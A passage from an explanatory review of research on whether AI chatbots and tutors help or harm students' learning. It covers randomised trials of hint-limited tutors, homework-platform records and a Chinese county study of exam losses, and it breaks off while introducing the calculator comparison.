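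The pooling method also obscures the result that worries teachers most, the loss with GPT Base. Contractor and Reyes first combined each study's estimates into one figure, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and then averaged across studies. The estimate for GPT Tutor was about zero and more precise than the estimate for GPT Base, so the Turkish trial enters the average at roughly −0.06 SD instead of −0.19.

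They also included only studies of students, which was reasonable for a question about education but left out the experiments on fractions, reading and programming libraries that found harm in adults. Their own positive result isn't in the average either.

The trials also compared chatbots with different kinds of teaching, and a chatbot may do well against lecture slides but poorly against a doctor teaching at the bedside. Some trials tested students within the hour, while others waited for an end-of-term exam.

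*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a newer meta-analysis, found that such differences were not significantly related to subject, trial length, type of task or model version. But a comparison between studies can easily miss a real difference when the studies vary in many ways at once.

Researchers randomly assign the tool, but students decide how to use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that trials such as the Turkish one therefore can't directly establish that a tool helps or harms learning by changing how much students think. Some researchers have randomly steered students towards using the same tool in a different way, which gives better evidence than comparing students who chose their own approach. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and the steering raised later test scores in four of them.

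Trials also differ in whether students can stop when they have finished. Suppose a chatbot increases learning per minute by 20 per cent, and a student uses it to finish an hour's assignment in 40 minutes. The student learns as much as in 48 minutes without it, which is 20 per cent less than in the full hour. In a laboratory that keeps everyone working for the hour, the same chatbot would increase learning by 20 per cent.

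The students in the Middlebury trial had 35 minutes and little else to do, so Contractor and Reyes do not predict that wider use of AI will raise learning overall. At home, many students use AI to save time, and the effect on their learning depends on what they do with that time.

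## Randomised trials of AI tutors that limit or time their help

Developers can stop a chatbot from giving full solutions, make students wait for help, or let the program control when help appears. In the Turkish trial, a tutor that gave only hints avoided the harm done by ordinary GPT-4, but its students did no better on the exam than those with books and notes.

Other trials of limited AI can look more favourable partly because of their comparison groups. If a limit only prevents harm, students using the limited AI will do better than students using the same AI without the limit, but about as well as students who practise without AI. A tutor may also do better than a class or a worksheet for reasons unrelated to its limits.

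### A chess program with one extra button

In 2025 Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani reported a 12-week experiment with 216 members of chess clubs. All had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger, according to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026), a blog post on the paper. Participants could earn bonuses of up to $150.

Everyone played training games against a chess program set to their own level. In important positions, the program alerted players that there was a best move to find, but didn't reveal it. After they moved, it confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed and why. Some players, chosen at random, also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they wanted it. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the button was the only difference between the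 groups.

Players without the button improved by 64 per cent over the 12 weeks, and players with it by 30 per cent, according to *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the researchers. Wharton business school's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, reports that tests several weeks after the training still showed a gap. The percentages aren't effect sizes, so we can't compare them directly with the results of other trials.

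Players with the button did better in the training games at first, but the others eventually caught up. Those with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game by the twelfth. They also played 24 per cent fewer training games. If gains were proportional to the number of games played, this would have cut the 64 per cent gain to about 49 per cent, so playing fewer games would explain less than half of the gap. The rest presumably came from what players did during the games.

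Most of the harm came from using the button in positions that players could have worked out with some effort. Using it in positions that were very easy or far too hard for them made little difference. This fits the assistance dilemma, since someone with no chance of finding a move loses little learning by looking at it. But players chose when to press the button, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the groups.

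Strong players overused the button as much as weaker ones. Having it harmed learning less among those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, but even they learned less than similar players without it.

The experiment had no randomly chosen group that trained without AI. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members who hadn't taken part, but those members didn't have the extra games or the payments, and may have been less keen. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the button reduced learning, but only weak evidence that the automatic tips increased it. Glessmer also doubts whether the result would hold where there is no single right answer, since a student may have to think about an AI's suggestion before accepting it.

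### Why players kept pressing it

The players knew that the button was bad for their chess. One said that using it "won't win me games against humans later on". When asked what training they would like in future, 40 per cent of those who had the button chose a version with no tips, the most popular answer in that group.

Poulidis and the Bastanis think overusing help is a problem of self-control. A good move is rewarding immediately, while the loss of skill shows up weeks later, so players who sincerely want to improve still press the help button when they reach a hard position. Hamsa Bastani compares having the button to keeping a jar of cookies in the kitchen cupboard. If they are right, telling students that answers harm learning won't be enough, because students already know that.

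*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026), a theoretical paper about junior researchers, shows that an extra option can make people worse off if it is tempting and resisting it takes effort. Economists usually assume this can't happen, because people can ignore the option. In an invented example, working out a chess move takes 2 points of effort now and gives the player 5 points of skill later, a net benefit of 3. Pressing a button that shows the move gives 1 point of satisfaction now and nothing later. If ignoring the button takes 1.5 points of effort, the player still works out the move but gains only 1.5 points. If ignoring it takes 2.5 points, working out the move would gain them only 0.5, so they press the button. The player is worse off in both cases, even though they press the button only in the second.

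The players' answers and the rising number of requests support this explanation, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The program also had a leaderboard that ranked players partly on performance, which may have given them another reason to look up good moves.

Hamsa Bastani suggests making students wait perhaps 30 seconds for a hint, or limiting the number of hints per session. The chess experiment tried neither, but an experiment with logic puzzles charged for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved puzzles alone, then had cheap AI help, expensive AI help or none, and finally solved more puzzles alone. Between the two unaided stages, participants' rate of earning rewards rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help.

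People asked for help less often when it cost more, and their learning seems to have suffered less as a result. But those with no help improved most. The evidence is weak, because even if low-cost help and no help were equally effective, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between them almost one time in ten.

### Three right answers in a row

The largest of these trials took place in March 2026 in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a program called NUMI with more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8. The students used it for one mathematics lesson of about 50 minutes and took a short test without it a week later.

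All students watched videos, practised problems and immediately saw whether their answers were right. Without AI, a student who made a mistake saw the worked solution. With AI, a tutor beside the problem took the student through the solution step by step after the first mistake, then alternated between showing the solution and going through it step by step after later mistakes. Students could also press "Help me get started" to see two possible first steps, one correct and one based on a common misconception. They then had to attempt two more questions before the button came back.

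The researchers also required a randomly chosen half of the students to get three questions in a row right before moving on, while the others could move on more freely. They expected AI to work better with this rule, because a student who uses the tutor to get past one question still has to solve the next. Each student was also randomly assigned to practise one of two topics but was tested on both, so the researchers could check whether any gains were limited to the topic practised.

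Without AI, the rule led students to complete 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and made them 29 percentage points more likely to get three in a row right, but a week later they did no better than students without the rule. Some may have got three in a row by guessing or because the problems were so similar, and others may have understood the method and then forgotten it.

The AI tutor slowed students down. Among students with the rule, those who also had the tutor completed about three fewer questions in the first exercise. After a mistake, students with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right, but took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. The comparison after mistakes is less reliable than the test results because AI also affected which students made mistakes, and when.

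On the test a week later, students with both AI and the rule correctly answered the question matching the first exercise 40.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.0 per cent for those with the rule alone. AI made almost no difference on the matching question from the topic they hadn't practised. It also made no clear difference for students without the rule.

The gain of about 3 points is small and uncertain. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 6–7% of the time. The gain is about 0.06 SD, but effect sizes look smaller when the outcome is a single right-or-wrong question, because that is a noisy measure. It may be more useful to compare the gain with the effect of practice, which raised scores on the same kind of question by 4.3 points among students with neither AI nor the rule. If the estimate is right, AI added most of another lesson's worth of practice.

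The result on the first exercise was the most favourable of several comparisons. Oreopoulos and colleagues concentrate on that exercise because nearly everyone attempted it, while students with AI had less time for the second, which was harder. FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor* reports that the advantage didn't extend to more challenging problems. Oreopoulos and colleagues, however, report that the effects of AI looked stronger on harder questions, so it isn't clear whether the benefit holds for them.

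This trial is a stricter test of AI than most because the comparison group had the same videos, problems and feedback, as well as worked solutions. It suggests that a tutor that makes students work through their mistakes can add a little to a good practice program. It doesn't show how NUMI compares with ordinary ChatGPT or with a pencil and textbook.

### When unlimited access worked better

Delaying access to an AI tutor seems to have reduced learning in the Berlin economics trial. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025, *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study seven pages of an introductory textbook. One group had only the text, a second could also use a GPT-4 tutor that drew its answers from the course material, and a third got the same tutor after reading alone for ten minutes. All three groups then took a 25-question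 multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor.

Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that the delay would help by making students read first. Instead, compared with students who had only the text, those with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher and those who had to wait scored 0.13 SD higher. The 0.13 SD difference could easily be due to chance. The 0.21 SD gap between the two tutor groups is also uncertain, since chance alone would produce one that large about 7% of the time.

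Students with unlimited access still read the textbook for nearly six minutes on average before their first question, and asked more questions as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor became available. Fischer and colleagues think students did better when they could clear up confusion as it arose instead of saving up their questions.

Students misjudged which approach was better. On average, they thought it best to read for 15 to 17 minutes before using the tutor, longer than anyone in the trial had to wait. Students in the delayed group enjoyed preparing for the test more than those with only the text and were more confident about their scores, although their scores weren't significantly higher.

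The Berlin result doesn't mean that students should have unlimited access to answers for homework. There were no exercises for the tutor to complete, and students couldn't finish early, so they had little to gain by letting it do the work. In the chess experiment, by contrast, the button performed the skill that players were trying to learn. The Berlin test also came straight after studying.

The effects may also vary between learners. In the Berlin trial, the benefits appeared mainly among students who had done poorly on an earlier test and those who said they rarely procrastinated. The second group resembles the keen chess players who lost less from having the button. But the trial was too small to give reliable results for subgroups.

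In a trial in Munich, 275 students worked on a programming task with ChatGPT, with a tutor called Iris that gave hints but withheld full solutions, or with only ordinary web resources. Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) reports that both AI groups got higher marks on the exercise than the group without AI, but learned no more about the concepts and were no better at understanding code.

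Iris was the only tool that increased students' interest in the task for its own sake, and the university treats this as a reason to prefer it. Greater interest might lead students to learn more over a semester, but the trial covered only one exercise. The university also warns that easy access to solutions can hide weaker learning, although this trial found no difference in learning between Iris and ChatGPT.

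Limits seem to help most where unlimited access does harm. It did harm in the Turkish and chess experiments, where the AI could supply the answers or moves that students were learning to find. In Munich, ChatGPT did no measurable harm, so there was none for Iris to prevent. In Berlin, the tutor with unlimited access was helping, and the delay took some of that help away. This explanation is tentative because it rests on four trials that also differed in age, subject and length.

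### Steering students who have the same tool

Developers can also steer how students use a chatbot without changing its abilities. The table breaks down the six steering experiments that Contractor and Reyes found. Each effect is the difference on a later test between learners who had the steering and those who used the AI without it.

| Experiment | How researchers steered learners | Difference on the later test |
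|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | A tutoring prompt that withheld answers | +0.18 SD |
| Gallegos | Written guidance | +0.22 SD |
| Hou and colleagues | A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 SD |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Required students to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 SD |
| Bassner and colleagues (the Munich trial) | A tutor that gave hints | No clear difference |
| Franco and colleagues | Written guidance | No gain |

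The table compares people who used AI with and without steering, so it doesn't show whether steering left them better off than people without AI. In the Turkish trial, for instance, the gain of 0.18 SD only made up for the loss from GPT Base. Kreijkes and colleagues required students to take notes rather than limiting the AI. Students could ask it anything but had to do something with the reply, much as students learn more from a worked solution when they explain it to themselves.

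Simply advising students gave mixed results. Gallegos found a gain from written guidance. Franco and colleagues found that it led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't raise their exam scores. Similarly, the Help Tutor had changed how students asked for hints without improving their geometry. Pasting in questions may be a sign of low effort, and students who stop may not try harder.

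Hou and colleagues' result is several times larger than the others. The six don't include the chess and Berlin experiments, which also changed how learners could use a single tool. Including the chess experiment would strengthen the case for limits, while the Berlin one, at −0.21 SD, would count against it.

### Compared with a class or a human tutor

The best-known success for AI tutoring comes from a physics course at Harvard. Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and their colleagues had 194 undergraduates learn about surface tension and fluid flow, one from an AI tutor and the other in class, in a randomly assigned order. The classes used active learning, in which students spend much of the time working on problems instead of listening to a lecture, and the researchers built the tutor around the same teaching principles.

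Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* that students learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor as from active learning, in less time. The published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), describes the gain as significant and adds that students felt more engaged and motivated.

The Harvard classes were a demanding comparison because they had been refined over years. But the two conditions differed in several ways. For example, students worked one-to-one with the tutor, while a class has to move on together. No group studied alone with a textbook or used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the tutor's limits. Each student spent only one lesson with the tutor, so the trial isn't evidence for replacing the course. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course.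 Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that the researchers see such tutors as a way to introduce new material before class, leaving more class time for harder problems and group work.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a seven-week trial comparing AI with human tutors among 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When a student got the first question on a topic wrong, they received either a pre-written hint about the likely mistake or an online chat with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor would write the messages or LearnLM, an AI model trained for teaching, would draft them.

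LearnLM was instructed to ask questions that would lead students to find their own mistakes, and not to reveal the answer. A qualified teacher read each draft message and could change it before the student saw it.

| Share of students answering correctly | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a teacher checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, straight after the help | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
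| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's lead over the hints was 28 points on the question students had just discussed and 10 points on a question from the next topic. The second figure is better evidence of learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with it, and the platform's topics build on one another. But they might have answered it only minutes after the tutoring, so the result doesn't measure retention.

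LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is less certain, because the data are compatible with anything from a 1.4-point disadvantage to a 12.4-point advantage. The same teachers tutored students and checked LearnLM's drafts, and some said they had picked up new ways of asking questions from it, which could have narrowed the gap.

The teachers left about three quarters of LearnLM's drafts unchanged and found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. When they stepped in, they most often changed the pace because students were losing patience with the questions. One teacher described students who had the right answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM kept asking them to explain it. A tutor that withholds answers may therefore depend on somebody noticing when a student is losing patience, and the trial doesn't show how well LearnLM would have worked without a teacher.

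*StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study in the US, to AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring. Here too, the AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, although the AI tutors had fairly simple instructions for planning lessons and holding a conversation.

### Revising for science exams

Trials in English schools come closer to comparing a tutor with studying alone. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) studied Medly, an AI tutor for GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England usually take at 16. Medly sets exam-style questions, marks pupils' written answers against the exam boards' criteria and adjusts the difficulty as they go. Pupils in Years 9 and 10 revised a topic they had already studied in biology, chemistry or physics. Randomly chosen pupils used Medly for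 about 30 minutes a week for four weeks, while the others had 30 minutes a week to revise it however they liked.

On a test afterwards, pupils assigned to Medly averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the comparison group averaged 11.39, a difference of 0.33 SD (95 per cent interval 0.18 to 0.48). The estimated effect was positive in all three subjects. Some pupils in the comparison group used other revision websites, so the trial didn't compare Medly only with notes and textbooks.

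However, 929 pupils took the first test and only 644 took the second. The comparison group lost 33 per cent of its pupils and the Medly group 28 per cent, so the remaining groups may no longer have been alike. The test was also closer to what Medly pupils had practised than a national exam would be, which tends to produce larger effects. An AI marked the answers before teachers checked them, and few teachers reported how the revision had gone.

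Medly pupils also got practice questions, marking and a set weekly task, any of which could have raised their scores whether or not the tutor withheld answers. To isolate the effect of the limits, researchers would need a third group that got the same questions and marking, with full solutions on request. Some teachers reported that pupils differed in how willing they were to work through the steps instead of seeking an immediate answer, so some pupils might be better suited to a tutor that gives full solutions.

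## Homework records and exam results in ordinary schools and colleges

Nearly all of the AI trials lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks, and the researchers decided which tool students had. At home, students choose their own tools and can use them for years. Records from homework platforms and exam offices cover this kind of use, but the students in them weren't randomly assigned to use AI or not, so users may differ from non-users in other ways.

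### Copied physics homework at MIT

Students could get answers without doing the work long before chatbots existed, usually from friends. In *Patterns, correlates, and reduction of homework copying*, Palazzo, Lee and colleagues (2010) looked for copied answers in the records of an online physics homework system. They studied four physics classes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to Toporek's *The Cost of Copying Homework* (2010).

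According to MIT News' *Homework copying can turn As into Cs, Bs into Ds*, the researchers counted a problem as copied if the time between a student opening it and submitting all the correct answers was too short for an average student to read the problem and type the answers. This method would miss a student who left the page open for an hour before copying.

Most students copied less than 10 per cent of their problems, but some copied more than 30 per cent. Two nights before the deadline, these heavy copiers had done about 15 per cent of the week's work, while students who copied little had done about half. Students copied three times as often after the midterm exams as in the first three weeks.

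Copying homework problems that required an algebraic answer was associated with a decline of about 2 standard deviations, relative to classmates, on similar exam problems over the semester. Heavy copiers were over three times as likely to fail the course, even though they had started with equal ability in mathematics and physics. Copying was not significantly associated with how much students learned about physics concepts.

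The result for concepts is the best reason to think that copying itself did some of the damage, since students who were just lazy should have done worse on both conceptual and algebraic questions. However, students may learn concepts mainly in class and algebra mainly through homework. Heavy copiers also started late and ran out of time, so they probably had less time to revise. Some students may have begun copying because they were already falling behind, which would fit the rise in copying after the midterms. The 2 SD figure therefore probably overstates the effect of copying.

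Over three years, MIT moved to smaller, more interactive classes, introduced letter grades in one course and made the homework system harder to copy from. Copying fell from about 11 per cent of problems to less than 3 per cent, and fewer students failed. Better teaching alone could have reduced failures, so these results don't settle the question either.

Arnold Glass and Mengxue Kang (2020) followed college courses for eleven years and reported that a growing share of students did better on homework than on later exam questions about the same material. The data predate ChatGPT, but students could already find many answers online.

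### Comparing changes instead of scores

Researchers who can't assign students at random often use difference-in-differences. They measure how much one group changed after it started doing something, and subtract how much a comparison group changed over the same period. For example, they might compare students who start using AI in January with students who never use it.

| Invented average exam scores | December | June | Change |
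|---|---|---|---|
| Started using AI in January | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| Never used AI | 62 | 66 | +4 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −8 |

The two groups have the same average in June, but the users' average fell by 4 marks while the non-users' average rose by 4, perhaps because the June exam was easier. If the users would also have gained 4 marks without AI, then AI lowered their average by 8. Comparing only the June averages would show no effect, and looking only at the users' change would show half of it.

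Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. They can't test it directly, but they can check whether the two groups' scores moved together in the months before anyone used AI. Even if the scores did, the estimate will be wrong if something else that affects scores changed for the users when they started using AI. A student who loses interest in school in January may start copying from a chatbot and also stop revising, and the −8 would include the effect of both.

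### Problems that students can paste into a chatbot

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) applied this method to records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program that more than four million students use each year. They compared types of problems instead of groups of students. A student can paste a word problem about taxi fares into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. In other problems, students have to read a graph or move parts of one on the screen, so there is no text to paste. If students were using chatbots to get through their work, they should have sped up on word problems after ChatGPT came out, but not on graph problems.

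The data are 3.2 million records of students learning a topic between 2015 and 2025. The table shows the change in time spent on word problems, relative to graph problems, eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

| Students | Change in time on word problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1% | −9% to +7% |
| Middle school | −9% | −15% to −3% |
| High school | −31% | −37% to −25% |
| College | −27% | −34% to −19% |

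The time students spent on graph problems hardly changed. The age pattern also makes sense, since older students do more of their work unsupervised. These figures assume a steady decline, which for college students was 2.8 per cent a quarter. Assuming a single sudden drop instead gives 10 per cent for college students and 14 per cent for high school students. These estimates are closer to averages over the whole period.

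Spending less time doesn't have to mean learning less, because a student who gets a good explanation may need less time. The researchers therefore turned to a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student should take. Some students take it in a supervised test centre and others take it alone, often at home. Unsupervised students became about 12 per cent faster on word problems relative to graph problems. Supervised students didn't become faster, so students had not simply got better at word problems. But this comparison covers only the time taken to answer test questions, and nobody has checked whether the much larger fall in study time would disappear under supervision.

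The placement test also gives some evidence about learning. One question in thirty is chosen at random, regardless of the student's earlier answers. On these questions, under supervision, the odds of answering a word problem correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. For example, if students had been getting 60 per cent right, a 25 per cent fall in the odds would reduce that to about 53 per cent.

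The estimate is based on 6,698 answers to 66 questions over 22 quarters, an average of fewer than five per question per quarter. In the same example, the data are compatible with a fall from 60 per cent to anywhere between 46 and just under 60. When the researchers shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" at random, they got a gap at least as large as the observed one 5.6 per cent of the time, or 2.7 per cent when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty.

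Among unsupervised students, the odds of answering a word problem correctly rose by 85 per cent, enough to raise a success rate of 60 per cent to about 74 per cent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that AI is the only likely reason for the results to move in opposite directions, but two separate causes could produce the same pattern. Students taking the test alone may have asked a chatbot for the answers, which would raise their scores whatever they had learned. Supervised students may have got worse at word problems for some other reason. For example, pupils who missed school during the pandemic may read less well, and word problems require more reading than graphs do.

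The researchers never observed anyone using AI. The study-time data and the placement test also cover different students, so the researchers can't show that those who hurried through their practice were the ones who later got questions wrong. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth was formerly an intern there. Their conclusion is unflattering to the company, since it implies that the program gives students credit for things they don't know.

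This comparison will probably become less useful. Chatbots can now read pictures of graphs and some AI agents can operate a web browser, so students can use AI to answer graph problems more easily than they could in 2022.

### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) report the largest estimates of harm in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, a study of 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in a county in central China. The county has over a million people and an income per head of a little under 6,000 dollars.

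The local education bureau supplied monthly closed-book exam results, weekly homework scores, and the time between a student opening each assignment online and submitting it. It also had results from the two exams that matter most to Chinese families, the entrance exams for high school after grade 9 and for college after grade 12. In June 2025 the students reported in a survey when they had first used generative AI. About 80 per cent had used it by then, up from almost none in 2022.

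Because students started using AI at different times, the researchers compared each month's new users with students who never used it, measuring how much both groups had changed since the month before the new users started. They then averaged the results across the starting months. A simpler calculation that pools all students can give wrong estimates when effects grow over time, because it partly uses earlier users as a comparison group for later ones.

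| Measure | Effect after 6–10 months (entrance exams: two years or more) | Average over all users so far |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% | +11% |
| Time per assignment | −19 minutes | −12 minutes |
| Monthly exams | −20% | −13% |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | −7% |
| College entrance exam | −18% | −7% |

The percentages are shares of the average score of students who had not started using AI. Before users started, their scores were almost the same as those of students who never used AI, and the two groups' scores moved in parallel. After they started, their homework time fell 30 per cent, from 64 minutes to about 45, and their exam scores declined over roughly six months before levelling off.

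People often quote the entrance-exam figures without the information in the last column. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, reports that overall performance on the high-school entrance exam fell by 24 per cent by June 2025, but that figure applies only to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier. The average loss among all users was about 7 per cent, and a second method gave an estimate of 5 to 6 per cent. Strömberg and colleagues think the loss grows slowly because these exams cover several years of work, most of which recent users had learned before they had AI.

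The evidence on entrance exams is also weaker than the evidence on monthly exams, because each student takes an entrance exam only once or twice. The researchers therefore could not check whether users' and non-users' scores on those exams had been following the same trend.

### Fast homework and low exam marks

Students who didn't use AI generally spent at least 50 minutes on an assignment, and those who spent longer got better marks on both homework and exams. More than half of AI users finished in 20 to 50 minutes. They got very high homework marks, about what a chatbot would score on similar questions, and very low exam marks.

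Strömberg and colleagues treat finishing homework in under 50 minutes as a sign of outsourcing, and in under 45 as a sign of full outsourcing. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 per cent finished in under 50 minutes and 50 per cent in under 45. Users who took 50 to 65 minutes did as well on exams as non-users who took equally long, and got higher homework marks. These users had been average students before they started using AI, so the result doesn't simply reflect the best students continuing to do their own work.

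This suggests that AI did little harm to students who kept spending time on their homework. But the researchers sorted students by how they behaved after getting AI, and they acknowledge that the link between homework time and exam marks may not be causal. The students who kept spending time on homework may have had stricter parents or used AI only for checking.

Homework also became a misleading guide to learning. Among AI users with above-average homework marks, higher homework marks went with lower exam marks. Excellent homework would have given teachers less reason to worry about the students falling furthest behind. Teachers also usually see a student in only one subject, where a fall of this size is fairly common even without AI.

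Students who said they used AI for less than an hour a week lost about 5 per cent on monthly exams, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30 per cent. The top third of students lost 24 per cent and the bottom third 16 per cent, as the generation effect would predict, although stronger students also had more marks to lose. Younger students lost more than older ones, which the researchers link to the extra supervised work in the upper grades.

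### Could something else explain the fall?

Henkel (2026) points out in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* that students reported their own AI use, that the homework platform measured time only indirectly, and that the paper contains little about the quality of the exams. Exam quality is probably the least serious of these problems, because the estimated loss was 23 per cent on exams that all the county's schools shared. Teachers could have set easier monthly exams for weaker classes, since schools write those themselves.

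In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes says that something else may have both led students to use AI and lowered their marks. Many Chinese parents move away for work, and their children's results often suffer. A child whose parents have just left might turn to a chatbot for help with homework.

Strömberg and colleagues reply that marks almost never fall by 20 per cent in six months for reasons other than AI use. Only five students had a fall that large while they weren't using AI. Most students had not yet started using it in 2022 and 2023, so if illness or family troubles often caused such falls, the falls should have shown up among these students. Demombynes accepts that such shocks could explain only a small part of the effect.

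However, the same number makes the survey look almost too accurate. Teachers sent out the survey link through their class chat groups, and about 5,000 students said they had never used AI. If one in twenty of them had in fact been heavy users, more than a hundred should have had falls of that size. Students in other studies have been less honest. At MIT, an anonymous survey found about a third less copying than the homework records showed. Rismanchian and colleagues describe an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

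Students also had to remember the month they started using AI, which could be more than two years earlier. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for their AI apps, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if students had given dates that were too late, their marks would have started falling before the reported date, and they didn't. Dates that were too early would only make the effect seem to build up more slowly. But people usually misremember dates in both directions, so some of the fall in marks would normally appear before the reported date.

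Some of the dates are also hard to reconcile with the history of the tools. One group said they had started in October 2022, but ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of November, and mainland China blocked it, though a few students got round the block. The students with two years of use, who account for the 24 and 18 per cent losses on the entrance exams, must have started by June 2023, before Doubao, one of the most popular tools in the survey, appeared that August. These students may have had early access to foreign chatbots, which would make them unusual, or they may have been thinking of older homework apps. Either way, their results are a poor guide to the effects of using a current chatbot for two years.

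### An unusually large effect

The monthly exam loss is 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which Demombynes calls "extraordinarily large". By comparison, a trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria raised scores by 0.31 SD.

Part of the reason is that the researchers measured the spread of scores using each student's average mark over seven to nine subjects. A student who does badly in physics may do well in history, so these averages vary less between students than marks in a single subject do, and the same loss equals more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, students lost 22 per cent, or 0.84 SD.

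That is still over four times Kraft's threshold for a large effect. Strömberg and colleagues note that their result is close in percentage terms to the 17 per cent loss in the Turkish trial of GPT Base. But the Turkish students' scores were low, so their loss was only 0.19 SD, less than a quarter of the loss in mathematics in China.

The saving in homework time also looks too small to explain the fall in exam scores. Students in the county spent about 42 to 44 hours a week on schoolwork, including 7 to 9 hours on homework. Users saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6 per cent of their schoolwork time, but their exam scores fell by 20 per cent.

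Students who copied everything would learn little from the time they still spent on homework, so they would lose the benefit of all 7 to 9 hours, or 17 to 20 per cent of their study time. That loss is closer in size to the fall in scores, but only half of the long-term users worked fast enough to count as fully outsourcing. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that these students may have copied other work too. They may also have learned less from lessons, because practice helps people take in new material. Both explanations are plausible, but the records can't confirm either.

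The differences between subjects are harder to explain. Losses were largest in politics, geography and history, at 27 per cent on average, compared with 17 per cent in English and 9 per cent in Chinese. But 66 per cent of students reported using AI for mathematics and 55 per cent for English, compared with only 30 to 40 per cent for each of the other subjects. About 80 per cent of students used AI for something, so at most half of these users can have used it for politics. If only that half had lost marks in politics, their marks would have had to fall by more than half. Students must therefore have lost marks in subjects where they said they didn't use AI. They may have misreported their AI use, or they may have been working less hard in general, whether or not AI was the cause.

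The Chinese records are good evidence that students who began using AI did better on homework and worse on exams. The direction of these changes matches the results of the Turkish trial and the experiments on recall. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the estimate of 1.4 SD needs to be confirmed elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

### Smaller losses, and none

Among students who had been using AI for five months, the estimated loss on monthly exams fell from around 25 per cent in early 2023 to 16 per cent in June 2025. The loss shrank by about as much among students who said they had started in October 2022, so the change didn't come from different kinds of students taking up AI. Strömberg and colleagues think students or teachers may have been adapting. But the 25 per cent estimate comes from the students with the least plausible starting dates, so the true decline may have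 been smaller.

The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* describes an analysis of more than 500,000 grades at the University of California, Berkeley. Since ChatGPT's release, the share of top A grades in courses with a lot of writing or programming has risen by 13 percentage points. The rise was concentrated in unsupervised homework, and supervised exams showed no comparable gains. Students might have learned as much as before while AI improved their homework. But if some lecturers adjust exam marks to the level of the class, those marks would not show a general decline in learning.

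Contractor and Reyes found gains from ChatGPT, but their students had no incentive to finish early, whereas most AI users in China spent less time on their homework.

Good evidence from ordinary schools is still scarce. Riley cites a Stanford University review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, which found only about 20 with credible evidence of cause and effect. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that, by June 2025, AI had lowered the average monthly exam score of all students in the Chinese county, including non-users, by 9.9 per cent. Comparing counties could help check this result. Students across a province take the same entrance exams, so if the estimate is right, counties where students took up AI early should have fallen behind those where they took it up late.

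## Whether the older tools are a good guide to generative AI

Students have had chatbots for about four years, so nobody has yet followed a class that used them throughout school. People often look to older tools to predict the long-term effects. Some point to calculators and expect the fears about AI to fade, while others point to teaching machines and expect students to learn less.

### "A calculator for words"

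Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, is probably the best-known person to make the comparison with calculators. In Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024), he likens schools' alarm about ChatGPT to earlier calls to ban calculators and search engines, and calls the reaction to calculators overblown. Business Insider reported him as saying that schools had adapted to calculators and changed what they tested, and that AI-written text was "a more extreme version of that". His argument has three parts:

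- When calculators arrived, people feared that students would stop learning mathematics.
- Schools adapted, and the feared harm did not happen.
- A chatbot does for words what a calculator does for numbers, so schools will adapt to it too.

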